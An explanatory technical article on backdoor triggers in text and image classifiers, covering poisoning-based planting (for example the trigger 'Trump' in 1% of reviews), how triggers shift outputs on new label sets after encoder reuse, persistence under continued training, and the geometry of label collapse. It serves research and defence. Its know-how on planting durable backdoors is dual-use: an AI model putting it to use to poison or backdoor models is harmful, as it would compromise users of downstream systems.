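# How backdoor triggers behave across tasks in neural classifiers, and where in the model they are represented

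## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does it mean for one to cross tasks?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model before anyone uses it. A backdoored classifier handles ordinary inputs normally, but gives an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word in a text or a small patch of pixels in a picture. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first attack of this kind to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They trained traffic-sign classifiers whose accuracy on ordinary pictures was within three percentage points of a clean classifier's, but which labelled over 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a small sticker on them.

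A backdoor attack requires interfering with a model's training and later putting the trigger into an input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses this requirement to distinguish backdoors from two related attacks. Other data poisoning attacks tamper with the training data but need no change to later inputs. Evasion attacks alter only the input, exploiting a weakness that a normally trained model already has.

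The attacker plants the trigger for one task, the backdoor task, which has its own set of possible answers, called a label set. People often download a trained model and adapt it to a different task, called a downstream task, with its own label set. A trigger crosses tasks if adding it to an input still changes the model's answers on the downstream task. Experiments on text and image classifiers have found that this often happens, even when the downstream label set doesn't include the answer the attacker wanted.

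### The encoder and the head

A neural classifier divides into two parts. The encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, the feature vector. The head turns that vector into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. For a single score, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write this as

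$$f(x) = v^\top g_B(x),$$

where $g_B$ is the encoder with its weights $B$, and $v$ is the head. With several labels the head holds one weight vector for each, and a label's score depends on how far the feature vector points along that label's weights.

A model that judges film reviews might have BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, as its encoder and a single layer with two outputs, Positive and Negative, as its head. To sort news articles by topic instead, a user can replace that head with one that has four outputs (World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech) and train it on labelled articles. The new classifier can build on what the encoder already learned about English. This saves a lot of computing and can also give a better classifier. Kumar and colleagues cite a case in which starting from an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large picture collection, raised accuracy on a smaller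 image task from 94% to 98%.

### How poisoned training data create a backdoor

An attacker who wants a backdoor in the film-review model mixes two kinds of training example. Most are ordinary reviews with their true labels. A small share contain the trigger and carry the target label, the answer the attacker wants, whatever the review itself expresses. In *The Ripple Effect* (2025), by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, the most extensive study of what such triggers do on unrelated text tasks, a share of 1% was enough. Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

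$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{triggered}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'_j),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of model weights, $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong or unconfident answer, $y_i$ is the true label of a clean example, $x'_j$ is an input containing the trigger, and $y_t$ is the target label. The clean sum is the ordinary training loss. The triggered sum falls only when the model answers $y_t$ on triggered inputs. Those inputs have little in common besides the trigger, so the easy way to reduce the triggered sum is to make the answer depend on the trigger.

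Gu and colleagues compare a backdoored network to two networks side by side, one classifying the input and the other detecting the trigger, joined by a last layer in which the detector's output can override the classifier's. The user has usually fixed the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network and has to train one set of weights to do both jobs.

It matters which weights backdoor training changes. Zhang and colleagues let it adjust the whole model, including the encoder. They then detached the head, because they assumed an attacker would publish only the encoder. Detaching the head would have removed any backdoor stored entirely there.

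Besides poisoning data, attackers can plant a backdoor by controlling the training procedure or modifying a finished model directly (*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, 2026), or by using malicious code (*SoK*, 2025). In "clean-label" attacks, the poisoned examples keep their true labels. According to NIST, these attacks typically need more poisoned examples. Gu's and Zhang's experiments both used changed labels, as in the loss above.

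Two numbers describe how well an attack worked on its own task. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Zhang and colleagues measured both for a BERT film-review model with the word "Trump" as trigger and Positive as target. Its clean accuracy was 92.04%, against 92.71% for the same model without a backdoor, and its attack success rate was 99.99%. Because the two accuracies are so close, a user who tested the model on reviews without the trigger would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

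Studies differ over which inputs to count when measuring attack success. Zhang and colleagues count every triggered test input, whereas *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) excludes those whose true label is already the target. This choice can greatly change the result on a two-label task. For example, a harmless model might be right 93% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, on a test set split evenly between the labels. Its attack success rate would be 50% if every input counts, but 7% if inputs that already have the target label are excluded. The choice hardly matters for an attack that succeeds 99.99% of the time, but many results on new tasks are well below that.

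### Three ways to reuse a classifier

The mildest form of reuse keeps the labels and changes the data. Gu and colleagues mention a sentiment classifier that moves from book reviews to DVD reviews. Whether the user keeps the old head or trains a new one, the possible answers are still Positive and Negative, so attack success rate means the same thing as before. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of reuse by moving from IMDb film reviews to SST2, another sentiment dataset, using encoders they had trained with a method meant to confine the trigger to sentiment tasks. Across four language models, the attack success rate ranged from 61.5% to 96.1%. Their SST2 test set held equal numbers of both labels and they counted every input, so a harmless model would score near 50%. The backdoor therefore worked at the top of the range but was weak at the bottom.

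A larger change replaces the label set and trains a new head for it. For example, the film-review encoder might be reused to sort news by topic, or to sort encyclopaedia entries into the 14 categories of the DBPedia dataset (Company, Athlete, Animal and so on). The user trains the new head on clean data, so it doesn't learn to treat the trigger as a signal for any label. The class it assigns to a triggered input therefore depends on the feature vector the encoder produces and on the weights the head learned from clean data.

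The border between these two forms of reuse is blurry. Gu and colleagues took a classifier of US traffic signs with three labels (stop, speed limit, warning) and retrained its last layers for five Swedish ones (information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning, other). They regarded this as a new task, but Zhang and colleagues regard it as nearly the same task and deliberately study tasks that are less alike. Zhang and colleagues also moved a topic classifier from one news collection to another with slightly different labels, and still reported attack success rates by treating the new label "Tech" as equivalent to the original "Sci/Tech". That seems reasonable. Whether the measure applies depends on whether the target label has a recognisable counterpart in the new set, which can be a matter of degree.

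In the remaining form of reuse, the user supplies new labels as words and trains no head at all. The standard example is CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, the user turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a dog", and the caption whose vector best matches the picture's vector wins. The score, in the notation of Xiang, Yang and Jiang's *Beyond Native Success* (2026), is

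$$s(x,t) = \gamma\, \frac{f_V(x)^\top f_T(t)}{\lVert f_V(x)\rVert\, \lVert f_T(t)\rVert},$$

where $f_V$ is the image encoder, $f_T$ the text encoder and $\gamma$ a learned scaling factor. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from the label descriptions, so in a sense the model still has a head. A user can replace the whole label set by typing different words, and may unknowingly type the attacker's target word or something close to it. The same image encoder can also be used with an ordinary trained head, without the text encoder. Xiang and colleagues treat the two set-ups as separate tests, since a backdoor that shows up in one may not show up in the other.

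### Frozen and retrained encoders

A user who trains a new head can freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, or train the encoder too. Kumar and colleagues call the first linear probing and the second fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues use "fine-tune" for training only the head. Gu and colleagues similarly kept the convolutional layers of their sign classifier fixed and retrained a larger head, made up of the three layers on top.

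When the encoder is frozen, a triggered review produces exactly the same feature vector after the encoder is reused as before, so the change the trigger makes to that vector, called the trigger displacement, is also the same. Any difference in results between two heads on the same frozen encoder and inputs therefore comes from the heads.

Retraining changes both parts of the model at once. A result from Kumar and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that enough clean data simply overwrites the backdoor. For a simplified model with a linear encoder, they showed that fine-tuning changes the encoder only along directions in which the training inputs vary. If $X$ is the matrix of training inputs and $u$ is a direction with $Xu = 0$, fine-tuning leaves the encoder's response to $u$ unchanged. In their experiments with deep networks, features also changed more for inputs that resembled the training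 data than for inputs that didn't.

They studied shifts in data, not backdoors. Still, clean downstream data will often lack the trigger, so the encoder's response to it might at least partly survive retraining. This inference is loose, because real encoders are not linear and an everyday trigger word like "Trump" will appear in many clean news articles.

### Measuring the effect when the target label is gone

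Suppose the target label was Negative, and the encoder is now used with the four-topic news head. Attack success rate would be the share of triggered articles that the model labels Negative. Because the news head has no such label, the rate is zero for every possible model, including one that ignores the trigger and one that puts every triggered article under Sports. Xiang and colleagues sensibly mark the test as not applicable when the downstream task lacks the attacker's target label, and "it is not counted as zero exposure". One could instead treat the label that most triggered inputs receive as the target, but the attacker never chose it, and some label will always be the most common.

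Zhang and colleagues compare how often the model gives each label with and without the trigger. Let $Q_j$ be the share of clean test inputs that receive label $j$, and $P_j$ the share when the same inputs contain the trigger. The output shift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \ln \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the triggered label shares from the clean ones is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. In one case, OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, was given a sentiment backdoor and then reused to decide whether tweets were about real disasters. The two labels had equal shares of 0.500 on clean tweets, but shares of 0.988 and 0.012 on triggered tweets. The frequent label contributes 0.988 × ln(0.988/0.500) = 0.673 and the rare one contributes 0.012 ×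 ln(0.012/0.500) = −0.045, so the divergence is 0.628.

The shift of 0.628 in the tweet example is close to the maximum. With two labels that are equally common on clean inputs, the shift cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693, which it reaches when every triggered input gets the same label. With 14 equally common labels the maximum is ln 14, about 2.64, so a larger shift on a task with more labels does not necessarily mean a stronger effect. The shift is also larger when every triggered input gets a label that is rare on clean inputs than when they all get a common one, and it has no finite value if the model never used that label on clean inputs. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ also changes the result, from 0.628 to about 1.52 in the tweet example.

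Output shift compares only totals, so it can miss changes to individual inputs. If a model splits 1,000 tweets 500 to 500 and the trigger flips every answer, the totals stay the same and the output shift is zero. A low value is therefore weak evidence that a trigger does nothing. Counting the individual inputs whose answers change would detect the flips, but it would also include inputs that were on the verge of changing anyway.

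A high value may not be due to the backdoor alone, because the trigger can carry meaning of its own. Putting "Trump" into a news article, for example, might push even a clean topic classifier towards some label. Gu and colleagues, who scored their Swedish sign classifier by its accuracy on triggered images, ran the same images through a classifier retrained from a clean US one. Only the part of a shift that such a control does not reproduce is due to the backdoor.

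## What happens to a trigger when the classifier is retrained for other labels?

Experiments on this question go back to 2017, when Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs and retrained it to classify Swedish ones. They modelled a user who downloads the US classifier from an online library, doesn't know about the backdoor, and has clean images of Swedish signs to train on. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which pick out shapes, and retrains only the three layers on top. In the 2019 journal version, Gu and colleagues explain that this was a common way to reuse image models. Tutorials recommended it to people who wanted to save training time or had few images.

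### From US to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues' retrained Swedish classifier was right on 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, a loss of 13.3 percentage points. A second Swedish classifier, retrained from a US model without a backdoor, fell only from 72.7% to 70.2% on the same images. So the trigger makes signs slightly harder to classify even for a model without a backdoor, and the backdoor accounts for the other 11 points or so of the loss.

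The loss varied by type of sign. On mandatory signs, the backdoored classifier lost 22.3 points and the control lost 4.8. The backdoored classifier had its largest drop, 22.6 points, on warning signs, but the control also lost 17.3 points there, so most of that drop had little to do with the backdoor.

The paper's abstract reports an average loss of 25%, about twice the 13.3 points above, but that figure is for a strengthened version of the backdoor. Gu and colleagues based this version on the average activity of each unit in the last convolutional layer of the US model, measured separately for clean and triggered images. Three groups of units were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger made no difference to the other units.

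The same three groups of units responded to the trigger on Swedish signs, as expected, because the user never retrained the convolutional layers. The new layers on top also responded to these units, which is more informative because those layers had trained only on clean signs. They did so possibly because clean signs left the units mostly inactive, so the new layers had no examples from which to learn to ignore them.

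Gu and colleagues then amplified these units in the US model, by factors of up to 100, and retrained a Swedish classifier from each version. Accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1% at a factor of 20 and 30.8% at a factor of 100. The first result is 25 points below the control's 70.2%, and this difference seems to be the source of the abstract's figure. The steady decline is good evidence that these units carry the trigger's effect into the new task.

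Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3% at an amplification factor of 20 and 59.4% at a factor of 100. The amplified units probably respond weakly to some clean signs, because amplifying units that are inactive on clean signs would not change accuracy on them.

We can tell from the accuracy in these results that the trigger causes mistakes, but not whether the mistakes are spread across the new labels or concentrated on one. The new task is also close to the old one, so the results may not hold for less similar tasks.

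### From film reviews to encyclopaedia entries

Zhang and colleagues addressed both points with text classifiers. They used four language models with 110 to 220 million parameters: BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5. They planted a backdoor in some of them while training on IMDb film reviews, and in others while training on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The results below are for the IMDb backdoors unless stated otherwise.

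Zhang and colleagues replaced the first word of 1% of the training reviews with a trigger word, which was "Trump", "Bolshevik" or "Twitter". The target label was either Positive or Negative. They then froze the encoder and trained a new head for an unrelated task. The head had one layer for BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and two for BART. To measure the output shift, they classified every test text as written and again with the trigger replacing its first word.

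All 24 combinations of model, trigger and target had attack success rates between 99.46% and 100% on film reviews. Their effects on other tasks varied much more.

The most striking case comes from DBPedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories. For BERT with the trigger "Trump" and the target Negative, putting "Trump" at the start of each entry raised the share labelled Animal from 6.09% to 99.88%, so nearly all entries about companies, villages and albums were mislabelled Animal. The output shift was 2.79.

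The table gives the output shift on DBPedia for all 24 backdoors.

| Model | "Bolshevik", Positive | "Bolshevik", Negative | "Trump", Positive | "Trump", Negative | "Twitter", Positive | "Twitter", Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.07 | 1.55 | 0.96 | 2.79 | 1.84 | 0.76 |
| BART | 0.07 | 2.39 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 0.23 | 1.50 |
| GPT-2 | 2.38 | 1.78 | 1.59 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| T5 | 1.01 | 2.34 | 0.35 | 3.80 | 0.09 | 3.72 |

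Zhang and colleagues report that triggered texts tend to end up in a single class, which is true of many of these cases but not all. BERT with "Bolshevik" and Negative spread the triggered entries over several classes, with 60.93% going to Company, 19.02% to means of transport and 14.74% to Animal. For BART with "Bolshevik" and Positive, the distribution of classes hardly changed. Company stayed at about 7%, Animal fell from 7.07% to 1.48%, and Plant rose from 7.11% to 12.29%. A user would be unlikely to notice such a change without looking for it.

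The largest number in the table needs some care. T5 with "Trump" and Negative put every triggered entry under Company, for a shift of 3.80. This exceeds 2.64, the maximum for 14 equally common labels. When every triggered input gets the same label, the formula for the output shift reduces to

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = -\ln Q_j,$$

where $Q_j$ is that label's share on clean inputs. A shift of 3.80 therefore means that T5's new head gave the label Company to only about 2% of clean entries. The trigger had much the same effect in BERT, where almost everything became Animal, but Animal was more common on clean entries and so the shift was smaller. Differences among the highest values in the table are mostly differences of this kind.

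The label shares on clean entries also show that some of the new classifiers were poor. The DBPedia test set has 1,000 entries in each category, so a perfect classifier would assign each label to 7.1% of them. The BERT classifier that labelled every triggered entry Animal assigned Album to 17.4% of the clean entries and Written Work to 1.4%. The excess over 7.1%, added up across all the labels it overused, shows that at least a fifth of its answers on clean entries were wrong.

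The trigger's large effects do not seem to be limited to heads that already performed poorly. GPT-2's shares on clean entries were all close to 7%, and its shifts were about as large as BERT's.

### Ten further tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested the "Trump" backdoors on ten smaller datasets while developing a way to confine a trigger to one task. The tasks include spotting spam, hate speech and fake news, and sorting products, school subjects and documents about cancer. The table below gives the median output shift over the ten tasks, calculated from their results for unconfined backdoors.

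| Model | Target Positive | Target Negative |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| BART | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| T5 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Six of the ten tasks have two labels. On a two-label task where clean inputs split evenly, a shift of 0.5 means about 95% of triggered inputs get the same label. Of the 80 shifts behind this table, 49 were above 0.5, so triggered inputs often collapsed almost entirely into one label. For BART and T5 with the target Positive, however, only one of 20 shifts was that large.

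The size of the shift can depend heavily on which label the attacker targeted. On the cancer documents, T5's shift was 0.0025 when the target had been Positive and 2.50 when it had been Negative. BART's spam classifier shifted by only 0.0015 and less than 0.0001 for the two targets. Shifts this small rule out a collapse into one label, though some answers may still have changed.

The cause of this pattern is unclear. Initially weak backdoors can't explain it, because "Trump" produced the target label on at least 99.96% of film reviews in BART and 100% in T5, whichever label was the target. An attacker who tests a backdoor on its own task therefore learns little about how visible it will be on another task. Similarly, knowing that a model has a sentiment backdoor tells a defender little about whether a topic classifier built on it is safe.

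### Backdoors without a target, images and larger models

In all the cases so far, the attacker trained the model to give one particular answer, which could explain why triggered inputs pile up on one new label. Zhang and colleagues tested an untargeted backdoor, meant only to make the model wrong. They put "Trump" into 5% of the AG News training articles and gave each one a random wrong topic. The resulting model classified 92.2% of clean articles correctly and 2.1% of triggered ones.

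Random guessing among four topics would be right about 25% of the time. The model scores 2.1% on triggered articles, so its output must still depend on their topics. The trigger therefore cannot have erased the encoder's information about the rest of the text.

With a new head for film reviews, the classifier still gave one label to 99.3% of reviews containing the untargeted backdoor's trigger, compared with 51.8% of clean reviews, an output shift of 0.62. The effect was smaller on two other tasks. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the label given to 62.5% of clean sentences was given to only 31.4% of triggered ones, a shift of 0.20. On MGB, a dataset with the labels Female, Male and Gender-neutral, the shift was 0.28, and no single label accounted for more than half of the triggered texts.

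So triggered inputs can collapse into one new label even when the backdoor had no target label, though three tasks are too few to show how often this happens. The traffic-sign experiment may be another example, because Gu and colleagues identified their three groups of units in activity maps from a US model they had trained to give random wrong labels to triggered signs.

Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor in ResNet18, a standard image network, while training it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The backdoor had an attack success rate of 99.9%. They then reused the network for SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. The trigger raised the share of images labelled 9 from 4.21% to 42.88%, and the labels 0, 4 and 6 almost disappeared. The labels 1, 3 and 7 still received about 14% or 15% of the images each. The output shift was large, at 1.05, but the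 images were not concentrated in a single class, as the encyclopaedia entries were in BERT.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two larger language models, OPT-1.3B and TinyLlama-1.1B, with the trigger "Trump" and the target Negative. They describe the results as consistent with those of the smaller models, which is right for some tasks. When the new task was to recognise environmental claims, the shifts were 1.33 for OPT and 2.56 for TinyLlama.

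Over all ten tasks, though, the larger models were affected less. Their median shifts were 0.31 and 0.23, compared with 0.74 to 0.85 for the four smaller models with the same trigger and target. On the cancer documents, they were 0.003 and 0.015, compared with 0.41 to 2.50 for the smaller models. Two larger models are too few to establish whether size is the reason, but the large effects found in BERT and GPT-2 may not hold for much larger models.

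### The backdoor or the word?

Part of each shift may come from the trigger word itself rather than from the backdoor. The trigger replaces the first word, and an encyclopaedia entry usually opens with the name of the thing it describes, so the replacement can delete part of that name. Gu and colleagues ran a clean-model control with traffic signs, but Zhang and colleagues report none for the output shift, so the size of this part is unknown.

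The results limit how much of the shift can come from the meaning of the trigger word or the loss of the word it replaced. For T5 on DBPedia, the trigger "Twitter" produced a shift of 0.09 when the target was Positive and 3.72 when it was Negative. "Twitter" replaced the same first words in both cases, so these two effects can't explain why one shift is about 40 times the other. The two cases differed in how the encoder and the head on top of it were trained.

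Both of BERT's "Trump" backdoors produced sizeable shifts, so the argument that the word's ordinary meaning is not responsible has to rest on which labels the entries moved to. If that meaning were responsible, we would expect entries to move towards Office Holder. Instead, that label's share fell with both targets, from 10.69% to 1.24% with Positive and from 13.59% to zero with Negative. Most triggered entries were classified as albums with the Positive target and as animals with the Negative target.

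With the target Positive, GPT-2 classified 56.51% of the entries beginning with "Trump" as Office Holder. This result is less clear-cut because the word's normal meaning may well have contributed to it. BART's small shift with the same trigger and target included a rise for Office Holder from 7.20% to 12.16%, which may be roughly the effect of the word's normal meaning alone.

The missing first word probably doesn't matter. In a separate test with AG News backdoors, Zhang and colleagues inserted the trigger at the start, middle or end of the text. There was a shift in every case, though its size varied with the position.

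They also applied a published backdoor-removal method to one of their AG News encoders before training new heads on it. The shifts on three tasks fell from between 0.60 and 1.06 to below 0.1, but the encoder's accuracy on AG News also fell, from 92.07% to 26.53%, which is close to guessing among four topics. An encoder this damaged may have stopped responding to most words, so the result is little evidence of how an undamaged, clean encoder would respond to "Trump".

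Backdoor training very likely caused the largest shifts. Without the control, we can't tell whether it also caused shifts of 0.1 or 0.2.

### When the encoder keeps training

All the text experiments above used frozen encoders. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) instead studied networks whose encoder weights change as they learn one task after another. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks with two kinds of object each, planted a backdoor in a ResNet18 during the first task, and then trained the network on the other four.

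Guo and colleagues compared three existing types of backdoor: one with a fixed trigger, following Gu and colleagues' design, one with a trigger that varies from picture to picture, and one clean-label attack. They trained the network on new tasks using Learning without Forgetting, which is meant to preserve old skills by using the network's own outputs for old tasks as part of the training signal for new ones. Even so, they report that all three attacks failed after two or three new tasks.

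To show this, they used heat maps that estimate which parts of a picture drive the network's prediction. When a picture of a dog had the trigger in the corner, the network at first relied on the corner and classified the picture as "cat". After learning a few more tasks, it relied on the dog's face and classified the picture as "dog". With a different training method, which replays artificial examples from old tasks, the clean-label attack failed at the second task, the fixed trigger at the third and the varying trigger at the fourth.

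Under Learning without Forgetting, the three attacks still had average success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks. An attack that always worked for the first three tasks and never afterwards would average 60%. The backdoors weakened considerably, but they must still have worked on a fair number of pictures late in the sequence, even though the dog in the heat maps was no longer one of them.

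Guo and colleagues attribute the fading to changes in the weights that hold the backdoor. They compared a backdoor tied to neurons whose weights later tasks barely changed with one tied to randomly chosen neurons. The backdoor in the stable neurons kept working through all five tasks, while the other broke down from the second task on. Two attacks that they designed to last had average success rates of 90% and 92% under Learning without Forgetting.

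Kumar and colleagues' result for linear encoders suggested that the response to a trigger could survive training on data that lack it. These experiments only partly support that. A deep network uses the same weights for many inputs, so training on clean pictures can change its response to the trigger. How much of the backdoor survives seems to depend on how much the new tasks change the weights it relies on.

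Ordinary backdoors in language models can fade even faster. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that when backdoored models were trained further on short programming problems and school mathematics, the persistence of two ordinary backdoors fell below 30% in every model, and often to 0% in the larger ones. The loss may have been greater because these new tasks differ more from the original task than one pair of CIFAR-10 objects differs from another.

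The same paper includes a fairly direct comparison between retraining a whole model and freezing parameters, using a backdoor built to survive further training. When all the weights could change and the new training data left out the original sentiment task, backdoor persistence was 67%. Accuracy on clean sentiment examples was only 81%, so the model was forgetting the task as well as the backdoor. When parameters were frozen, clean accuracy held up much better and the backdoor persisted completely. Users therefore face a dilemma, because freezing parameters to protect what a model has already learned also protects the backdoor.

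Both studies of continued training measure whether the trigger still produces the attacker's answer, but not how it shifts outputs under a new label set, as Zhang and colleagues did with frozen encoders. A trigger that no longer makes the classifier label dogs as cats could still push pictures towards some label of a later task. So although the drop in attack success is encouraging for a user who retrains the whole encoder, it is not evidence that the trigger has become harmless in the new task.

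## Why does the trigger push inputs towards particular new labels?

Zhang and colleagues trained the new heads only on clean data, yet many of the heads assigned nearly every triggered text to a single label. The geometry of a linear head shows how this can happen. The argument below assumes a frozen encoder and is a derivation, not an experimental result.

### How a displacement changes the scores

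Suppose the trigger adds the same displacement $d$ to the feature vector of every input. If $g(x)$ is the feature vector of a clean input, a linear head gives label $k$ the score

$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot g(x) + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the label's weight vector and $b_k$ is a constant. With the trigger, the score becomes

$$s_k(x') = w_k \cdot (g(x) + d) + b_k = s_k(x) + w_k \cdot d.$$

The trigger therefore changes each label's score by a fixed amount, $w_k \cdot d$, whatever the rest of the input contains. A triggered input gets the label $k^*$ if, for every other label $j$,

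$$(w_{k^*} - w_j) \cdot d \;>\; s_j(x) - s_{k^*}(x).$$

The left side is how much $k^*$ gains on its rival $j$ because of the trigger. The right side is the clean margin, the amount by which $j$ was ahead of $k^*$ without the trigger. If the gains exceed the margins for every input, the classifier labels every input $k^*$.

This condition does not depend on the old label set. Unless $d$ has no effect on the head's output or two labels tie for the largest $w_k \cdot d$, one label has the largest value, and a large enough displacement will move every input to that label, even though nobody chose it.

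The new label depends heavily on the classification head, as an invented example shows. An encoder produces two features, and the trigger adds $d = (4, 0)$ to them. Head A has no bias terms, and its weights for labels 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The trigger therefore changes the three scores by 4, 0 and −4, so label 1 gains 4 on label 2 and 8 on label 3. Nearly every triggered input goes to label 1, unless the other labels often lead it by that much on clean inputs.

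Head B uses the same encoder for another task, with the weights (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −1). With this head, the trigger adds 0, −4 and 2 to the scores for labels 1, 2 and 3. Label 3 gains the most, but only 2 more than label 1, so an input labelled 1 keeps that label if its score for label 1 was more than 2 above its score for label 3. The table shows what happens to two inputs under both heads.

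| Head | Clean features | Scores without trigger | Scores with trigger | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, −3 | 5, 2, −7 | 2 becomes 1 |
| A | (0, 0.5) | 0, 0.5, −0.5 | 4, 0.5, −4.5 | 2 becomes 1 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2, −1, −1.5 | 2, −5, 0.5 | stays 1 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.5, −4, 1.5 | 1 becomes 3 |

The same encoder and trigger can produce a collapse on one task and a modest effect on another. In Zhang and colleagues' results, for example, the T5 encoder with the trigger "Trump" and the target Negative had an output shift of 2.50 on cancer documents but only 0.16 on fake news.

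The derivation applies directly to the single-layer heads of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 if the displacement is constant. With deeper heads, such as those of BART and the Swedish sign classifier, the change in a score can depend on the input as well as on $d$. *TrojanZoo* (2020), an evaluation of backdoor attacks and defences, found that most attacks seemed to work regardless of the model placed on top of the encoder. It suggests this is because these models are usually simple, often a single layer, and so behave almost linearly.

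### Which part of the displacement the new head responds to

The derivation does not explain why $w_k \cdot d$ should be large for a head trained without triggered examples. The simplified model in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) helps divide the problem. In this model, a trigger moves poisoned inputs partly along a feature that matters for the ordinary task and partly at right angles to it. If the trigger has length $T$, strength $\alpha$ and overlap $h$ with the feature, the two movements are $\alpha h$ and $\alpha\sqrt{T^2 - h^2}$. Either movement can make a backdoor work on the original task.

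A new head should respond differently to the two parts of $d$. The reasoning behind Kumar and colleagues' result for linear encoders also applies to a linear head. If part of $d$ is at right angles to all the clean feature vectors, training doesn't change the head's response to that part, which is set by the head's random starting weights. Retraining the head from a different random start could then send triggered inputs to a different label. The rest of $d$ lies along directions that clean inputs also use, so the head's response to it depends on what the head learned about those directions. If that part dominates, the new label should be much the same across training runs, and perhaps across models.

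### A shift or a replacement?

The trigger might instead wipe out the input's own features and put a fixed vector $c$ in their place. The score of label $k$ would then be

$$s_k(x') = w_k \cdot c + b_k,$$

which doesn't depend on $x$ at all. Every triggered input would get the same label under any given head. A very large shift has the same result, so the BERT classifier that labelled nearly every triggered entry Animal is compatible with both models.

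Cases in which triggered inputs get several labels are more useful, because they could not occur if the trigger completely replaced the input's features. BERT with "Bolshevik" and the target Negative was one such case, and the house-number classifier was another. In these models at least, some of the input's own information reached the head. If the trigger adds a constant shift, the inputs that keep their label should be those with the largest clean margins. One could also train a head to recover the original labels from triggered feature vectors. It should succeed if the trigger shifts the vectors, but do no better than guessing if it replaces them.

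Another test is to subtract the average displacement from the features of triggered inputs. If the trigger shifts every feature vector by the same amount, this restores the clean vectors exactly. If the trigger instead replaces every feature vector with the same one, the subtraction turns them all into the average clean vector, so all inputs still get one label and accuracy on ten equally common classes is about 10%.

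Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, ran this test on image classifiers that kept their original labels. They averaged the displacement over 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, then subtracted the average at one of five depths in the network. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with a BadNets backdoor, subtracting it at any of the first four depths raised accuracy on triggered images from 5.27% to between 91% and 92%. Accuracy on clean images was 91.84%, so the trigger's effect at those depths was very close to a constant shift.

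At the last depth, which is closest to the input a new head would receive, the same correction reached only 78.64%. It reached 50.55% for Blended, an attack that mixes a second image into the picture, and only 4.27% for the Blind attack. By that depth, these networks had either discarded some of the picture's own features or shifted different pictures differently. The figure for Blind suggests something near replacement. The other two are well above the 10% expected under replacement but well below what a constant shift would give.

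A shift can also turn into a near-replacement on its way through a network. Language models such as BERT repeatedly rescale their feature vectors to a standard size. If a displacement $d$ is much longer than the feature vector $g$ it is added to, then

$$\frac{g + d}{\lVert g + d \rVert} \approx \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert},$$

and little of the original input remains visible after rescaling. This might explain some of the near-total collapses in text classifiers, but Ahlers and colleagues tested only images, and the label counts for text can't settle it.

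### Does the new label resemble the old target?

A simpler explanation is that triggered inputs go to whichever new label is most like the attacker's target. Zhang and colleagues examined this with BERT models that had a backdoor for AG News topics, triggered by "Trump", and a new head for the 14 DBPedia categories.

| Old target | Main new label | Its share, clean | Its share, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
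| Business | Company | 10.82% | 100.00% |
| Sports | Athlete | 7.98% | 99.99% |
| World | Office Holder | 9.54% | 99.94% |
| Sci/Tech | Animal | 17.01% | 98.87% |

They accept that the new label resembles the target for Business and Sports but see no resemblance for World and Sci/Tech. They therefore conclude they can safely rule out similarity as the root cause.

That conclusion is too strong for four cases. World news is largely about governments, and DBPedia's office holders are mostly politicians, so World could be counted as a match or a mismatch. If each backdoor had picked one of the 14 labels at random, and each target had one natural counterpart, the chance of at least two matches would be about 3%, and of at least three about 0.1%. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence for similarity, because it is easy to find a counterpart after seeing the result. Even so, similarity probably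 plays some part.

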